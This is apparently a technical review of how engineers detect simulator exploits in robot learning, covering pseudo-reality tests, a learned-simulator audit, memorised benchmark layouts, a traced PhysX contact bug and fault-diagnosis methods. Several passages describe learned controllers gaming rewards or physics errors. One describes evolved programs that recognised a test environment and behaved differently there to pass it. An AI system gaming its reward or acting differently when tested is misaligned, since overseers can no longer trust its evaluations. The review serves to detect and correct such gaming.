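Other studies have since used the noisier simulator to test controllers without a real swarm. Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari (2020), in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, compared ten design methods on four missions and ran each controller ten times in both simulators. With the smallest design budget, EvoStick's scores dropped sharply in all four missions, while most of the modular methods had a large drop in only one. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* (2020) similarly found that modular controllers lost less than evolved networks when the robots could send each other signals.

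These studies assume, as Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) describe, that a controller is more likely to work on real robots if it can first transfer to a pseudo-reality. The 2022 data give this some support when the controllers come from different families. However, Ligot and Birattari originally chose this pseudo-reality because it made EvoStick fall behind, so EvoStick's poor results are weaker evidence than they look. An independent check would need a simulator chosen without knowledge of which methods fail in it.

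A drop in performance also does not show which setting caused it, because the pseudo-reality changes the light sensors, the wheels and the detection of neighbors together. Finding the cause requires changing one setting at a time.

### A learned simulator that almost never predicts a fall

A test simulator can also replace the design simulator entirely. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) did this for the learned simulators described in the first section, which model the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Each network takes the robot's last 32 states and motor commands as input and predicts the next state. It then uses its own predictions as input, so a policy can train for many steps without physics calculations.

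The auditor built an ordinary physics model of the robot and first checked that walking was possible in it by running a policy released by the learned simulator's original developers. That policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Without this check, a new policy's falls could have been due to the physics model.

The auditor then trained policies in three rebuilt learned simulators and in the one the developers had released. The policies from the rebuilt simulators almost never fell in those simulators but fell in all 80 physics episodes. They had earned higher simulated rewards (3.79 to 5.13) than the policy from the released simulator (2.07), which fell in only 10 percent of its physics episodes. Although each policy earned its reward in a different simulator, anyone choosing by those rewards would have picked a policy that fell in every physics episode.

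Much of this happened because the training data contained no falls, so the networks had no examples to learn from. Even when the auditor gave them the true events leading up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. The policies had also moved far outside the recorded behavior, with simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. The policies were exploiting the simulator, because they earned rewards for movements that would have made a robot with ordinary physics fall over.

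The auditor briefly trained 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 became better at predicting the robot's state one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. The accuracy tests used recorded commands from a policy that walked well, so they did not cover other states that a policy might reach during training.

Testers also need to choose the score carefully. Policies trained in two badly damaged simulators never fell because they stood still, and they ranked third and fourth of nine on the physics model's ordinary reward. The auditor therefore added a score for following the commanded speed and direction. Standing still earned 0.069 on this score, and the developers' policy earned 0.942.

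Running a trusted policy inside each learned simulator was a better check than short-range accuracy. The auditor ran the developers' policy in the released simulator and its 18 copies, and measured how well the policy followed its commands. The results ranked the simulators in nearly the same order as the walking ability of the policies trained in them. However, the check may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the released simulator. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy to use.

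The audit involved one robot, one gait and no hardware. The physics model is a pseudo-reality, and the auditor calibrated it on the same recording that trained the rebuilt simulators. Those policies fell in every episode, which is still strong evidence against them because another policy could walk in the same model.

### Memorized layouts in a manipulation benchmark

A controller can also fail a changed test without having exploited false physics. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In the standard test, the objects are almost exactly where they were in the training demonstrations, so a policy can score well by repeating a memorized movement.

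*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings in a set of standard tests. Models that succeeded in more than 90 percent of the standard tests fell to 0 percent in the most heavily altered ones. Some made the same grasping movement when an unrelated object replaced the target, and some behaved the same way when the instruction was meaningless text.

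*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied object layout, camera view, the robot's starting posture, instructions, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent, with especially large drops when the camera view or starting posture changed. Rewording the instructions had little effect, and further tests showed that this was because the models largely ignored them.

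These policies resemble a T-maze robot that drives for a fixed time and then turns. They depend on a layout that stays the same in every trial, which is also possible in the real world. A memorized movement might therefore work on a real table with the objects in the right positions, while a physics exploit would fail there because the real table lacks the false effect it relies on.

An engineer can distinguish memorization from a simulator exploit by varying the layout and the physics separately. If a policy fails when a bowl moves by a few centimeters but tolerates different friction and contact settings, memorization is more likely. If it handles new layouts but fails when only the contact calculation changes, an exploit is more likely. A policy that repeats a fixed movement can also fail the physics test, because it cannot correct for a slippery object. When a policy fails both tests,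 the engineer should first train it on varied layouts and then repeat the physics test.

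## Changing one simulator setting to find what a result depends on

A test in a second simulator can reveal that a controller is fragile. To find out what the controller relied on, an engineer can rerun one suspicious trial with a single setting changed, keeping everything else the same, and see whether the outcome changes.

The repeat has to be exact because outcomes also vary by chance. Zhou and colleagues took 21 trials in which a simulated robot had failed to put a can in a basket, and handed control back to the policy one second before the trouble began. With nothing else changed, 10 of the 21 succeeded, because the policy happened to choose slightly different movements. If the researchers had also made the can heavier, they could easily have attributed those successes to the added weight.

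A physical robot cannot repeat a run exactly. *FactoryBench* (2026) pairs normal runs of an industrial robot with runs in which a fault begins at a chosen moment. The two recordings differ slightly even before the fault, so the researchers record several faulty runs and keep the one that best matches the normal run up to that point.

### Recording and replaying a trial

In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues described SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a benchmark's evaluation software. It records the robot's motor commands before every physics step, and every object's position, speed and contacts after it. Most of their experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed manipulation tasks with a physics step of 4 milliseconds. A fault can begin and end within one step, between two frames of a video.

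SimuGuard replays a trial by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded commands from the first step. Starting from a saved state would be quicker but unreliable. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that PhysX, the company's physics engine, can behave differently when it resumes from a state where objects are touching, because it keeps internal contact data that users cannot save. When Zhou and colleagues tried starting from saved states, objects ended up millimeters to centimeters away from their recorded paths.

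Other hidden values can also affect the result. RoboTwin's success checks use how far the robot was told to open its gripper, and replays that left this value out reproduced the recorded outcome in only 7 of 12 trials. With the value restored, replays reproduced the recorded outcome in all 12. In a larger check, 96 replayed failures matched their recordings in every digit.

### Three checks for motion that nothing explains

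SimuGuard looks for contact artifacts, meaning motion that starts at a contact and is faster than the robot or gravity can explain. An event has to pass three checks:

1. The object touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 cm, and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
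2. Its peak speed is more than 1.5 times the speed it could have gained by falling, √(2gΔz), where g is gravity and Δz is the height it dropped.
3. Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any moving body that could have passed the robot's push on to it. This excludes bread that moves because the robot has shoved its basket.

The second check in effect tests energy. An object that falls 10 cm reaches about 1.4 m/s, so it would have to move faster than 2.1 m/s to count, which would take more than twice the energy the fall could supply.

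On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26 percent (RoboLab) and 30 percent (RoboDojo) of the detector's flags were correct. The detector can therefore help choose trials for a person to inspect, but its raw counts should not be used directly to correct a score.

### Tracing a flying can to one constant

In one trial, a policy called LingBot-VA lowered a 10-gram can into a basket and let go. During a single step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can would have to fall about 25 meters to reach that speed. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted the trial as a failure.

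PhysX reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped by 27.5 mm, but the two pieces were actually 21 mm apart. The engine removes an overlap by pushing the objects apart, and it tried to remove this one within the step. Over 99 artifacts on the task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm. Removing that much in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 m/s.

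The false overlap came from the way PhysX measures distance. To find the closest points of two shapes, it works through a series of small triangles and discards those it considers too thin to use. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two of its sides, in meters, and the left-hand side equals four times the square of its area. For a right triangle with two short sides of length L, the left-hand side is L⁴, so the rule discards every such triangle with L below about 1.9 cm. That is far too coarse for a basket wall built from pieces the size of a fingertip. The search then stops early with the wrong closest points, a later calculation picks the wrong face of the wall, and the engine reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

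PhysX 5.4.0 replaced the constant with 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit on L to about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code on its own, using the recorded positions. With the old constant, the code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. Switching to the new constant eliminated all 20, and the code still found four real overlaps that served as a check. This is the clearest evidence in the study because only the constant changed between runs.

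A designer would be unlikely to put this constant on a list of features to randomize. Jakobi's method needs such a list in advance, whereas researchers using a replay can start from one strange event and work backwards.

### How many results the constant affected

The artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 trials on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the objects' exact positions, failed in the same way. RoboTwin skips any starting scene in which its demonstration fails, so the artifacts also affected which scenes it scored.

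With the smaller constant, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on the five tasks, compared with 89 with the original (p ≈ 0.02), and none of the new trials contained an artifact. The evidence is stronger for HyVLA, another policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its successes rose from 269 to 290 in 300 trials, and the number of trials with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed, with 721 successes in 780 trials using the original constant and 719 using the smaller one.

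Zhou and colleagues also report that the repaired simulator ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot. That result is fragile, because two of the five tied in the repaired simulator and another two differed by only one success in 100. HyVLA was one of that second pair, and its results from the larger sample would reverse their order.

Elsewhere the effect was small. On two benchmarks that use the MuJoCo engine, artifacts appeared in 2 of 400 and 5 of 300 trials. On RoboLab, which uses PhysX, correcting for them raised one policy's success rate from 28.1 to 28.5 percent.

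### The choice of setting decides the test

Finding the constant took a lot of investigation, and engineers will usually start with settings that are easier to change. A stress test shows how much depends on choosing the right setting. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at rest in its basket in 300 random poses, nearly all deeply overlapping the basket, and ran the simulation for half a second without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and traveled at least 4 cm.

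| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
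| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, faster contact response | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

Solver iterations are the rounds of calculation in which the engine refines its contact forces. Someone who varied only the can's mass and the number of iterations would have concluded that the throwing did not depend on the physics settings. Capping the speed at which the engine separates overlapping objects leads to the opposite conclusion. The zero in the table is almost guaranteed, because a can that leaves at about 0.1 m/s cannot meet the 1 m/s criterion, but the exit speeds support the same conclusion.

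NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* recommends this cap in its entry on overlapping objects that explode, so an engineer could have found the right setting there. The entry covers objects that start out overlapping, as they do in the stress test, so it explains the violent push but not why PhysX detected an overlap that did not exist.

### When to switch the change on

It also matters when in the replay the setting is changed. When Zhou and colleagues changed a setting from the first step, failures that involved no artifact also became successes. There were only two such failures on the can task, but the reason applies generally. A different setting alters every contact from the first grasp onward, so by the time the can reaches the basket, the replay has diverged from the trial that failed.

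They therefore introduced each change 0.1 seconds before the artifact and kept everything before that point identical to the recording. Of the 21 failures with an artifact on the can task, 18 became successes with separation speed capped at 1 m/s, 14 with a heavier can and 12 with more iterations.

More than half of the failures disappeared even with the two settings that had made almost no difference in the stress test. The false contact depends on exact positions, so a small disturbance may prevent it or send the can somewhere harmless. A changed outcome is therefore weak evidence about the cause unless the artifact also goes away. The can's median peak speed separates the three settings much better than the success counts do. It was 1.4 m/s with the cap, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can and 11.2 m/s with more iterations.

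As a control for side effects, Zhou and colleagues applied a brief version of the cap, on one object for 0.3 seconds, to 133 trials without an artifact, and no outcome changed. They applied it when the gripper first touched an object, though, so the control is weaker evidence about side effects at the moment of release.

### Four ways to correct the score

An engineer who has found the artifacts has several ways to score the trials that contain them. The table gives the results for the five container tasks.

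| Score | Treatment of trials with an artifact | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded outcome | Every ejection was the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Replay the recorded commands with the brief cap | The policy would have moved the same way without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Drop them | They were as hard as the other trials | 98.0% | 95.6% |
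| New runs | Run every trial again with the cap on throughout | The cap changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

For the replay score, LingBot-VA starts with 216 successes in 260 trials. It gains 21 failures that now succeed and loses 10 successes that now fail:

(216 + 21 − 10) / 260 = 87.3%

Excluding these trials seems too generous, because it removes 40 of the 44 failures, and some of those trials may have been hard for other reasons, such as a can released too close to the wall.

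New runs with the cap changed the task itself the most. LingBot-VA's success at placing various objects in a basket fell from 18 of 20 trials to 10 of 20, and HyVLA's fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22. HyVLA's success at placing bread in a basket also fell, from 20 of 20 to 14 of 20. The engine probably has to separate objects quickly in ordinary contacts too, so a setting that suppresses an artifact for a third of a second can be a poor permanent fix.

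Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score as an estimate, but recommend repairing the engine where possible. That seems right, because which policy ranks first depends on the score used. HyVLA leads on the reported score, and LingBot-VA leads under exclusion.

### Checking quantities that should stay constant

SimuGuard starts from an event that looks wrong. A fault that makes every movement slightly wrong may produce no such event, but it can still change a quantity that should stay constant under the laws of physics. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses such quantities to locate faults.

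A frictionless pendulum shows the idea. If its length is L, its angle from straight down is θ and its angular speed is ω, then its energy per unit of mass is

E = ½L²ω² − gL cos θ

and E stays constant as the pendulum swings. Suppose a programmer has typed 10.3 for gravity instead of 9.8. The simulated pendulum then conserves the version of E with 10.3 in it, so the version with 9.8 rises and falls by 0.5 L cos θ. That reveals the fault. Trying other values for gravity until E stops changing recovers the 10.3.

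The full method has the same two stages, screening and attribution. Screening tests a list of known constraints, such as conserved energy or a rigid link's fixed length, and reports which ones fail. Attribution works out the conserved quantity from the simulated movements, then adjusts one physical parameter at a time and reports whether any single change explains that quantity.

The researchers planted 15 faults in models of a two-link pendulum and a two-joint arm. With noise-free data, screening identified the broken constraint in all 15 cases and raised no false alarms on two simulators without faults. Attribution identified the correct parameter in all seven cases where a single parameter was wrong. A plain comparison of matched trajectories also detected all 15 faults, but could not show what had broken. The list of constraints makes the faults easy to locate, because an ordinary statistical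 test given the same list identified 14 of the 15.

They then compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 standard simulated environments and found no changes in the physics, but the screening had some unexpected limits. In the standard version of the two-link pendulum, the time step is so long that energy drifts by about 0.36 percent, and this drift hid a 30 percent error in a link's mass. With a step a quarter as long, screening could locate an error of 0.1 percent.

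For a chaotic double pendulum, two releases differed only by rounding after the first step, by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the gap grew tenfold every 32 steps until the movements no longer resembled each other. Almost any change to a chaotic system will eventually alter the outcome, in replays as well, so an engineer should look at the first step where two runs separate.

The method needs a trusted set of constraints, and by default it looks for one wrong parameter at a time. It also needs very clean data. With measurement noise of only 0.001, it identified the right parameter in 2 of 7 cases. The method does not cover walking robots with many contacts, which simulator exploits often involve. Contact faults need other tools, such as *PHYFU* (2023), which searches for inputs that make a physics engine break physical laws. One of the bugs it found was that the Brax engine checked for contact only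 at the end of each time step, although objects can touch partway through.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael see their screening method as a complement to domain randomization, which varies parameters but relies on the equations around them being right. Screening can detect a term missing from those equations.

### Artifacts that earn points

Unlike simulator exploits, most of the artifacts in the RoboTwin audit lowered the policy's score. But 19 of LingBot-VA's successes on the container tasks also contained an artifact, and 10 of these became failures when the researchers briefly capped the ejection. In some, the ejected can happened to land back in the basket. A search that trained in this simulator would have rewarded these like any other success.

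Evolved robots have exploited almost the same mechanism. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes soft simulated robots whose simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground undetected. The engine then pushed the cells back out, and the energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers stopped this by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time step. Because they made all three changes, the account does not show which was necessary, but replaying one robot with each change alone could have shown that.

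SimuGuard's detector would need some changes to catch this, because it detects objects that move without help from the robot, and here the robot itself gains the energy. A better check would compare the robot's gain in mechanical energy with the work its motors have done. For a motor with torque τ turning at speed v, the work in a step of length Δt is τvΔt. If the robot's energy rises by more than its motors' total work, and nothing else is pushing it, the simulator has supplied the rest. This check would still miss the hide-and-seek players who rode on boxes, because the simulator allowed them to apply the force that moved them.

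Replays are also harder to interpret when the score drops. A policy that reacts to its sensors cannot correct its movements during a replay, so a success that didn't rely on an artifact may still fail once the physics changes. When Zhou and colleagues replayed 197 successes without an artifact in the repaired engine, 27 of them failed. A better way to test a suspected exploit is to let the policy control the robot again with the setting changed, and to run a trusted controller in the same conditions. If only the suspected policy loses its score, the change probably removed something it was exploiting.

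If training continues after a simulator fault is repaired, the agents may learn to exploit another. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders in the hide-and-seek game first won by running away forever behind a wall that they carried with them. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to force the ramps through the area's walls, where the seekers could not use them.

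## What a pass or a failure shows

When an engineer varies the simulator, a controller's score either holds up or drops. The behavior behind the score either would work on the real robot or would not. That makes four possible outcomes, and two of them are misleading:

| | Score holds up | Score drops |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior that would work on the real robot | Correct pass | False alarm, usually because the behavior has little margin for error |
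| Simulator exploit | Missed exploit, because every draw contains the same error or the controller adapts to each draw | Correct detection |

A pass is stronger evidence that a controller is genuine when exploits rarely pass. Suppose 30 percent of an engineer's high-scoring controllers rely on an exploit, and variation causes 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the genuine ones to fail. A controller that passes then has about a 9 percent chance of relying on an exploit, and one that fails has about a 77 percent chance.

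Now suppose that most exploits in this simulator come from an error that the variation doesn't cover, so only 20 percent of them fail the test. A pass then lowers the chance of an exploit from 30 percent to 28, which is hardly worth the computing time.

### Errors that every draw shares

Varying a parameter changes a number in the simulator's equations but not the code that solves them. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that even extensive randomization leaves the engine's contact solver, time integrator and motor model unchanged. An exploit that depends on an error in that code can therefore work in every draw. This is why, in the stress test by Zhou and colleagues, a can ten times heavier still flew out of its basket almost as often.

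*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes three physics exploits that are useful test cases. It reports no variation tests on them, so the judgments below about what would have detected them are this report's own analysis.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks. The simulator for the swimmers first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. The errors are small for slow movements, but some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

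A single oscillating part shows why varying the mass would probably have missed this. If the part has mass m, position x and speed v, and a springy muscle of stiffness k pulls it back to the center, Euler's method with a time step h gives

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − h(k/m)x

Comparing the part's energy before and after the step shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + h²k/m. This is greater than 1 for any mass and stiffness, so the part gains energy in every draw. With h = 0.01 seconds and k/m = 400, the energy grows about 50-fold in a second. Adding 20 percent to the mass reduces that to about 27-fold, which is still plenty of free energy. Halving the time step reduces it to about 7-fold, and an integrator that conserves energy would remove the gain altogether. (Drag would absorb some of the energy in water, but the comparison is the same.)

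Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they touched the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. Varying their masses might have changed how high they flew, and varying friction might have made the movement a little harder. But the error depended on how the corners met, so a creature that could bring them together would probably still have taken off. Running the creatures with a different collision routine would have been a much better test.

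The third exploit involved a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. In 1997 a search for programs to control its brakes almost immediately found some that looked nearly perfect. These programs made the braking force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator scored as no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) lists the aircraft this braking system had to handle, which weighed 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 meters per second. If the 1997 search covered the same conditions, varying the mass sixfold did not prevent the exploit. A number format with a larger range would have prevented it, and a simple calculation would have exposed it. Stopping an aircraft from 70 meters per second within 300 meters takes an average deceleration of about 8.2 m/s²,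 so the force cannot have been zero.

Feldt wanted programs that would fail independently of each other, and evolved 80 of them under 16 different settings. The same environment evaluated them all, and the paper calls it a single point of failure. Randomized simulators have the same weakness, because a controller tested with a thousand sets of parameters in one engine is still tested against only one collision routine.

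### Changing the engine

Running the controller in a different engine replaces much of the shared code at once. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami rebuilt Sims's system so that users could swap its physics engine on the fly. Lei and colleagues trained a single policy in several engines at the same time. The policy controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to copy recorded movements while staying within half a meter of them on average.

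A policy that passes in one unfamiliar engine can still fail in another. For one movement, a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization in the engine IsaacGym succeeded in every trial in Genesis, where it had not trained, but in only 10 percent of trials in MuJoCo. Training in both IsaacGym and IsaacSim also gave 10 percent in MuJoCo, and adding Genesis to the training raised this to 100 percent.

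The benefit was much smaller across all 14 movements. Without parameter randomization, the policies trained in three engines succeeded about 56 percent of the time in MuJoCo, compared with 50 percent for those trained in IsaacGym alone.

A drop in success rate in a new engine is also only weak evidence of an exploit, because engines differ in many ordinary ways. Policies trained only in Genesis succeeded in 4 percent of trials in IsaacGym, and it seems unlikely that exploits caused nearly all of those failures. Lei and colleagues report successful runs on the real G1 for policies trained in several engines, but they don't compare them with single-engine policies there. We therefore don't know whether the policies that failed in MuJoCo would also have failed on the robot.

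The second engine's settings also matter. Zhou and colleagues found that Bullet, another physics engine, pushes the can out of a 20-millimeter overlap at about 1 m/s by default, but at about 10 m/s when its error correction is turned up. An engineer could therefore see the violent ejection disappear or return depending on the error-correction setting.

Engines may also share simplifications, such as bodies that never bend, and mixing engines doesn't correct an error they all share. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of engines can have a smaller reality gap than any one of them, but the proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every single engine.

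### When a controller works out which simulator it is in

Jakobi argued that controllers have to ignore a made-up simulator feature that changes between trials, because relying on it would make their scores unreliable. This holds for a controller that reacts the same way in every trial. But the feature stays fixed during each trial, so a controller with memory can use the first few seconds to work out which version of the simulator it is in and adjust its behavior.

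Suppose there are two versions of the contact formula, each with its own exploit. An exploit earns 10 points per second under its own version and 1 under the other, while ordinary walking earns 7 under both. If each version comes up half the time, either exploit alone averages 5.5, so walking scores higher. But a controller with memory can try one exploit for two seconds and switch to the other if it scores poorly. In 20-second trials, this controller averages 10 when the first exploit matches the version and 9.1 when it doesn't, or 9.55 overall, which is well above the 7 from walking.

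The controller uses both versions, even though they need not have anything in common, much as the T-maze robot harmlessly used the side of the light. A controller with memory can do this if each version can be exploited in some way and the controller can tell them apart soon enough.

Akkaya and colleagues found that their robot hand's policies do gather this kind of information. The policies had a memory, but nobody had trained them to store physical quantities in it. The researchers trained a second, small network to predict from this memory whether a property of the simulator was above or below its average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial. A few seconds later, they were right more than 80 percent of the time for the cube's size, but only 50 to 60 percent for its mass.

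When the small network chose among eight size bands, less than five seconds of handling provided about 0.9 bits of information, slightly less than the one bit needed to halve the number of possibilities. The memory also held more information when training had been more varied. In the block-turning task, size guesses were 68 percent accurate for the policy with the narrowest automatically widened ranges and 83 percent for the one with the widest. The second policy had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

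The team then interfered with the policy's memory during simulated trials. Later cube flips normally took about 4 seconds, and the first took about 1.6 seconds longer. Erasing the memory after ten flips slowed the policy down again, but by much less than 1.6 seconds, so much of the slow start must have come from awkward starting positions. Randomly changing the simulated physics mid-trial without erasing the memory also slowed the policy, and it caused more failures than erasing the memory did. The researchers suggest that the policy was still acting as if the old physics applied.

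These results show that a trained policy can identify the simulator it is in well enough to change its behavior, which is all that an exploit like the one in the example would require. They don't show that the hand used an exploit, because knowing a cube's size and mass also helps to turn a real one.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a more extreme case, with small self-copying programs instead of robots. Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured the mutants in a separate test environment that always used the same inputs. Programs evolved that recognized these inputs and stopped copying themselves, passed the test, and then resumed copying at their faster rate. This behavior could evolve because the programs' survival depended on the test, which is another reason to keep a test simulator out of the search.

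A good reply to the worry about memory is that the same ability helps on real robots. He and Xu describe a controller for the four-legged Unitree A1 that infers the effects of its surroundings from recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. They also describe a network that was trained on histories from randomized simulators and controlled the humanoid Digit as it walked outdoors. Akkaya and colleagues had the impression that, on the real hand, the policy dropped the cube more often early in a trial, before it could have learned much about the cube, but they did not count the drops.

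Removing the suspected false effect from the simulator and running full-length trials is therefore better than rejecting a controller for having a memory, or removing the memory just to make testing easier. A controller that falls back on a gait that doesn't exploit simulator errors should also walk on the robot, while one that can only try exploits will keep failing.

### Real behavior with little margin for error

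False alarms are most likely when a movement is fast or precise and the controller doesn't correct it as it happens. But Jakobi points out that even the most brittle movements can transfer if the task tolerates enough error.

A throwing robot shows how much the task matters. Ignoring air resistance and the height of release, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

v²/g

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a bin two meters away and must land it within 10 centimeters of the bin's center, or 5 percent of the distance. Distance depends on the square of the launch speed, so the speed must be within about 2.5 percent of the correct value. If the simulator varies motor strength uniformly by up to 10 percent in either direction, and speed changes in proportion, an uncorrected throw succeeds in only about a quarter of the draws. With a margin of 50 centimeters, the same throw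 would succeed in all of them.

If the engineer measured the real motor to within 1 percent, the throw would work on the robot even with the small bin. The test correctly shows that the throw needs an accurate motor, but the engineer would be wrong to conclude that the throw relies on false physics.

When the variation is present during the search, the search can discard the discovery before anyone sees it. If a hit earns 10 points, a throw that succeeds in a quarter of the draws averages 2.5. A robot that reliably earns 4 points by rolling the ball part of the way will replace the thrower, even if the thrower would have evolved to adjust its aim within a few more generations. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that for a hard enough task with enough variation, training from scratch would fail because the policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

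A behavior that works in the real world can still fail. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, it worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. The circuit can't have exploited a simulator, because none was involved, but it would have failed a test that varied the temperature. Whether that failure matters depends on where the circuit has to work.

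Unusual behavior is not always delicate, however, so rejecting odd-looking solutions on sight can discard robust ones. Small robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning, which looks clumsy, coped better with differences between individual robots than the classic design did. They were also less likely to get stuck in corners. A robot arm with a disabled gripper was probably more delicate. It hit a box at just the right angle and speed to force its fingers open around it, which probably depends closely on friction and the box's position, though the account mentions no test of either.

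### Flaws in the reward

Varying the physics does not usually reveal a badly written reward. A simulated robot can stand still to collect a bonus for staying upright even when the physics is correct.

Sims's land creatures are a clear example. Their fitness was their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. If a uniform tower of height L tips over without its foot slipping, its top hits the ground at a speed of

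√(3gL)

The top of a two-meter tower lands at about 7.7 m/s whatever the tower weighs, because mass cancels out of the calculation. Friction matters only if the foot slips. A creature that falls this way could pass a wide variation test, and the pass would be correct because a real tower falls in the same way. The mistake was to reward falling, which Sims corrected by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

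Often the best check is for a biologist or engineer to watch the movement. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by how high their center of gravity rose, which rewarded some for being tall. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better, which looked like a breakthrough. When Krcah watched them move, he saw that they had a heavy head on top of a long pole and, instead of jumping, kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled head first.

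Variation does help when the loophole is a pattern in the test itself. In another experiment, simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the agents evolved to switch between eating and not eating without looking at the objects. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

### Which check to run next

These steps begin with the cheapest check and finish on the robot:

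1. Watch several high-scoring trials, and score them with a second measure of the task. If the robot is not doing the task, correct the reward and search again.
2. If it is doing the task and its score holds up under variation, change what all the draws had in common. Start by halving the time step, but keep the controller's commands at the same rate, or the test will change two things at once. Then try another integrator or engine, and run a trusted controller there too.
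3. If only the suspect controller fails in step 2, give it control again with one setting changed at a time until its advantage disappears. Repair that part of the simulator and repeat the search.
4. If the controller has a memory, redraw the physics halfway through some trials. A short stumble is normal. If the controller never recovers, it may have settled on a behavior that works in only some of the simulators, so test it with the suspected false effect removed.
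5. If the score drops under ordinary variation, compare the failed draws with the values that the real robot could have. If all the failures lie outside those values, narrow the ranges. If some lie inside, run the controller at the best estimates in a second engine. Success there suggests a real but delicate behavior, which may need a more accurate measurement or some feedback. Failure there calls for step 3.
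6. Try the remaining controllers on the real robot, including any delicate ones worth saving, with limited power at first and a number of trials fixed in advance. If a controller fails there after passing in simulation, record the movement and look for the first moment at which it departs from the simulated one.
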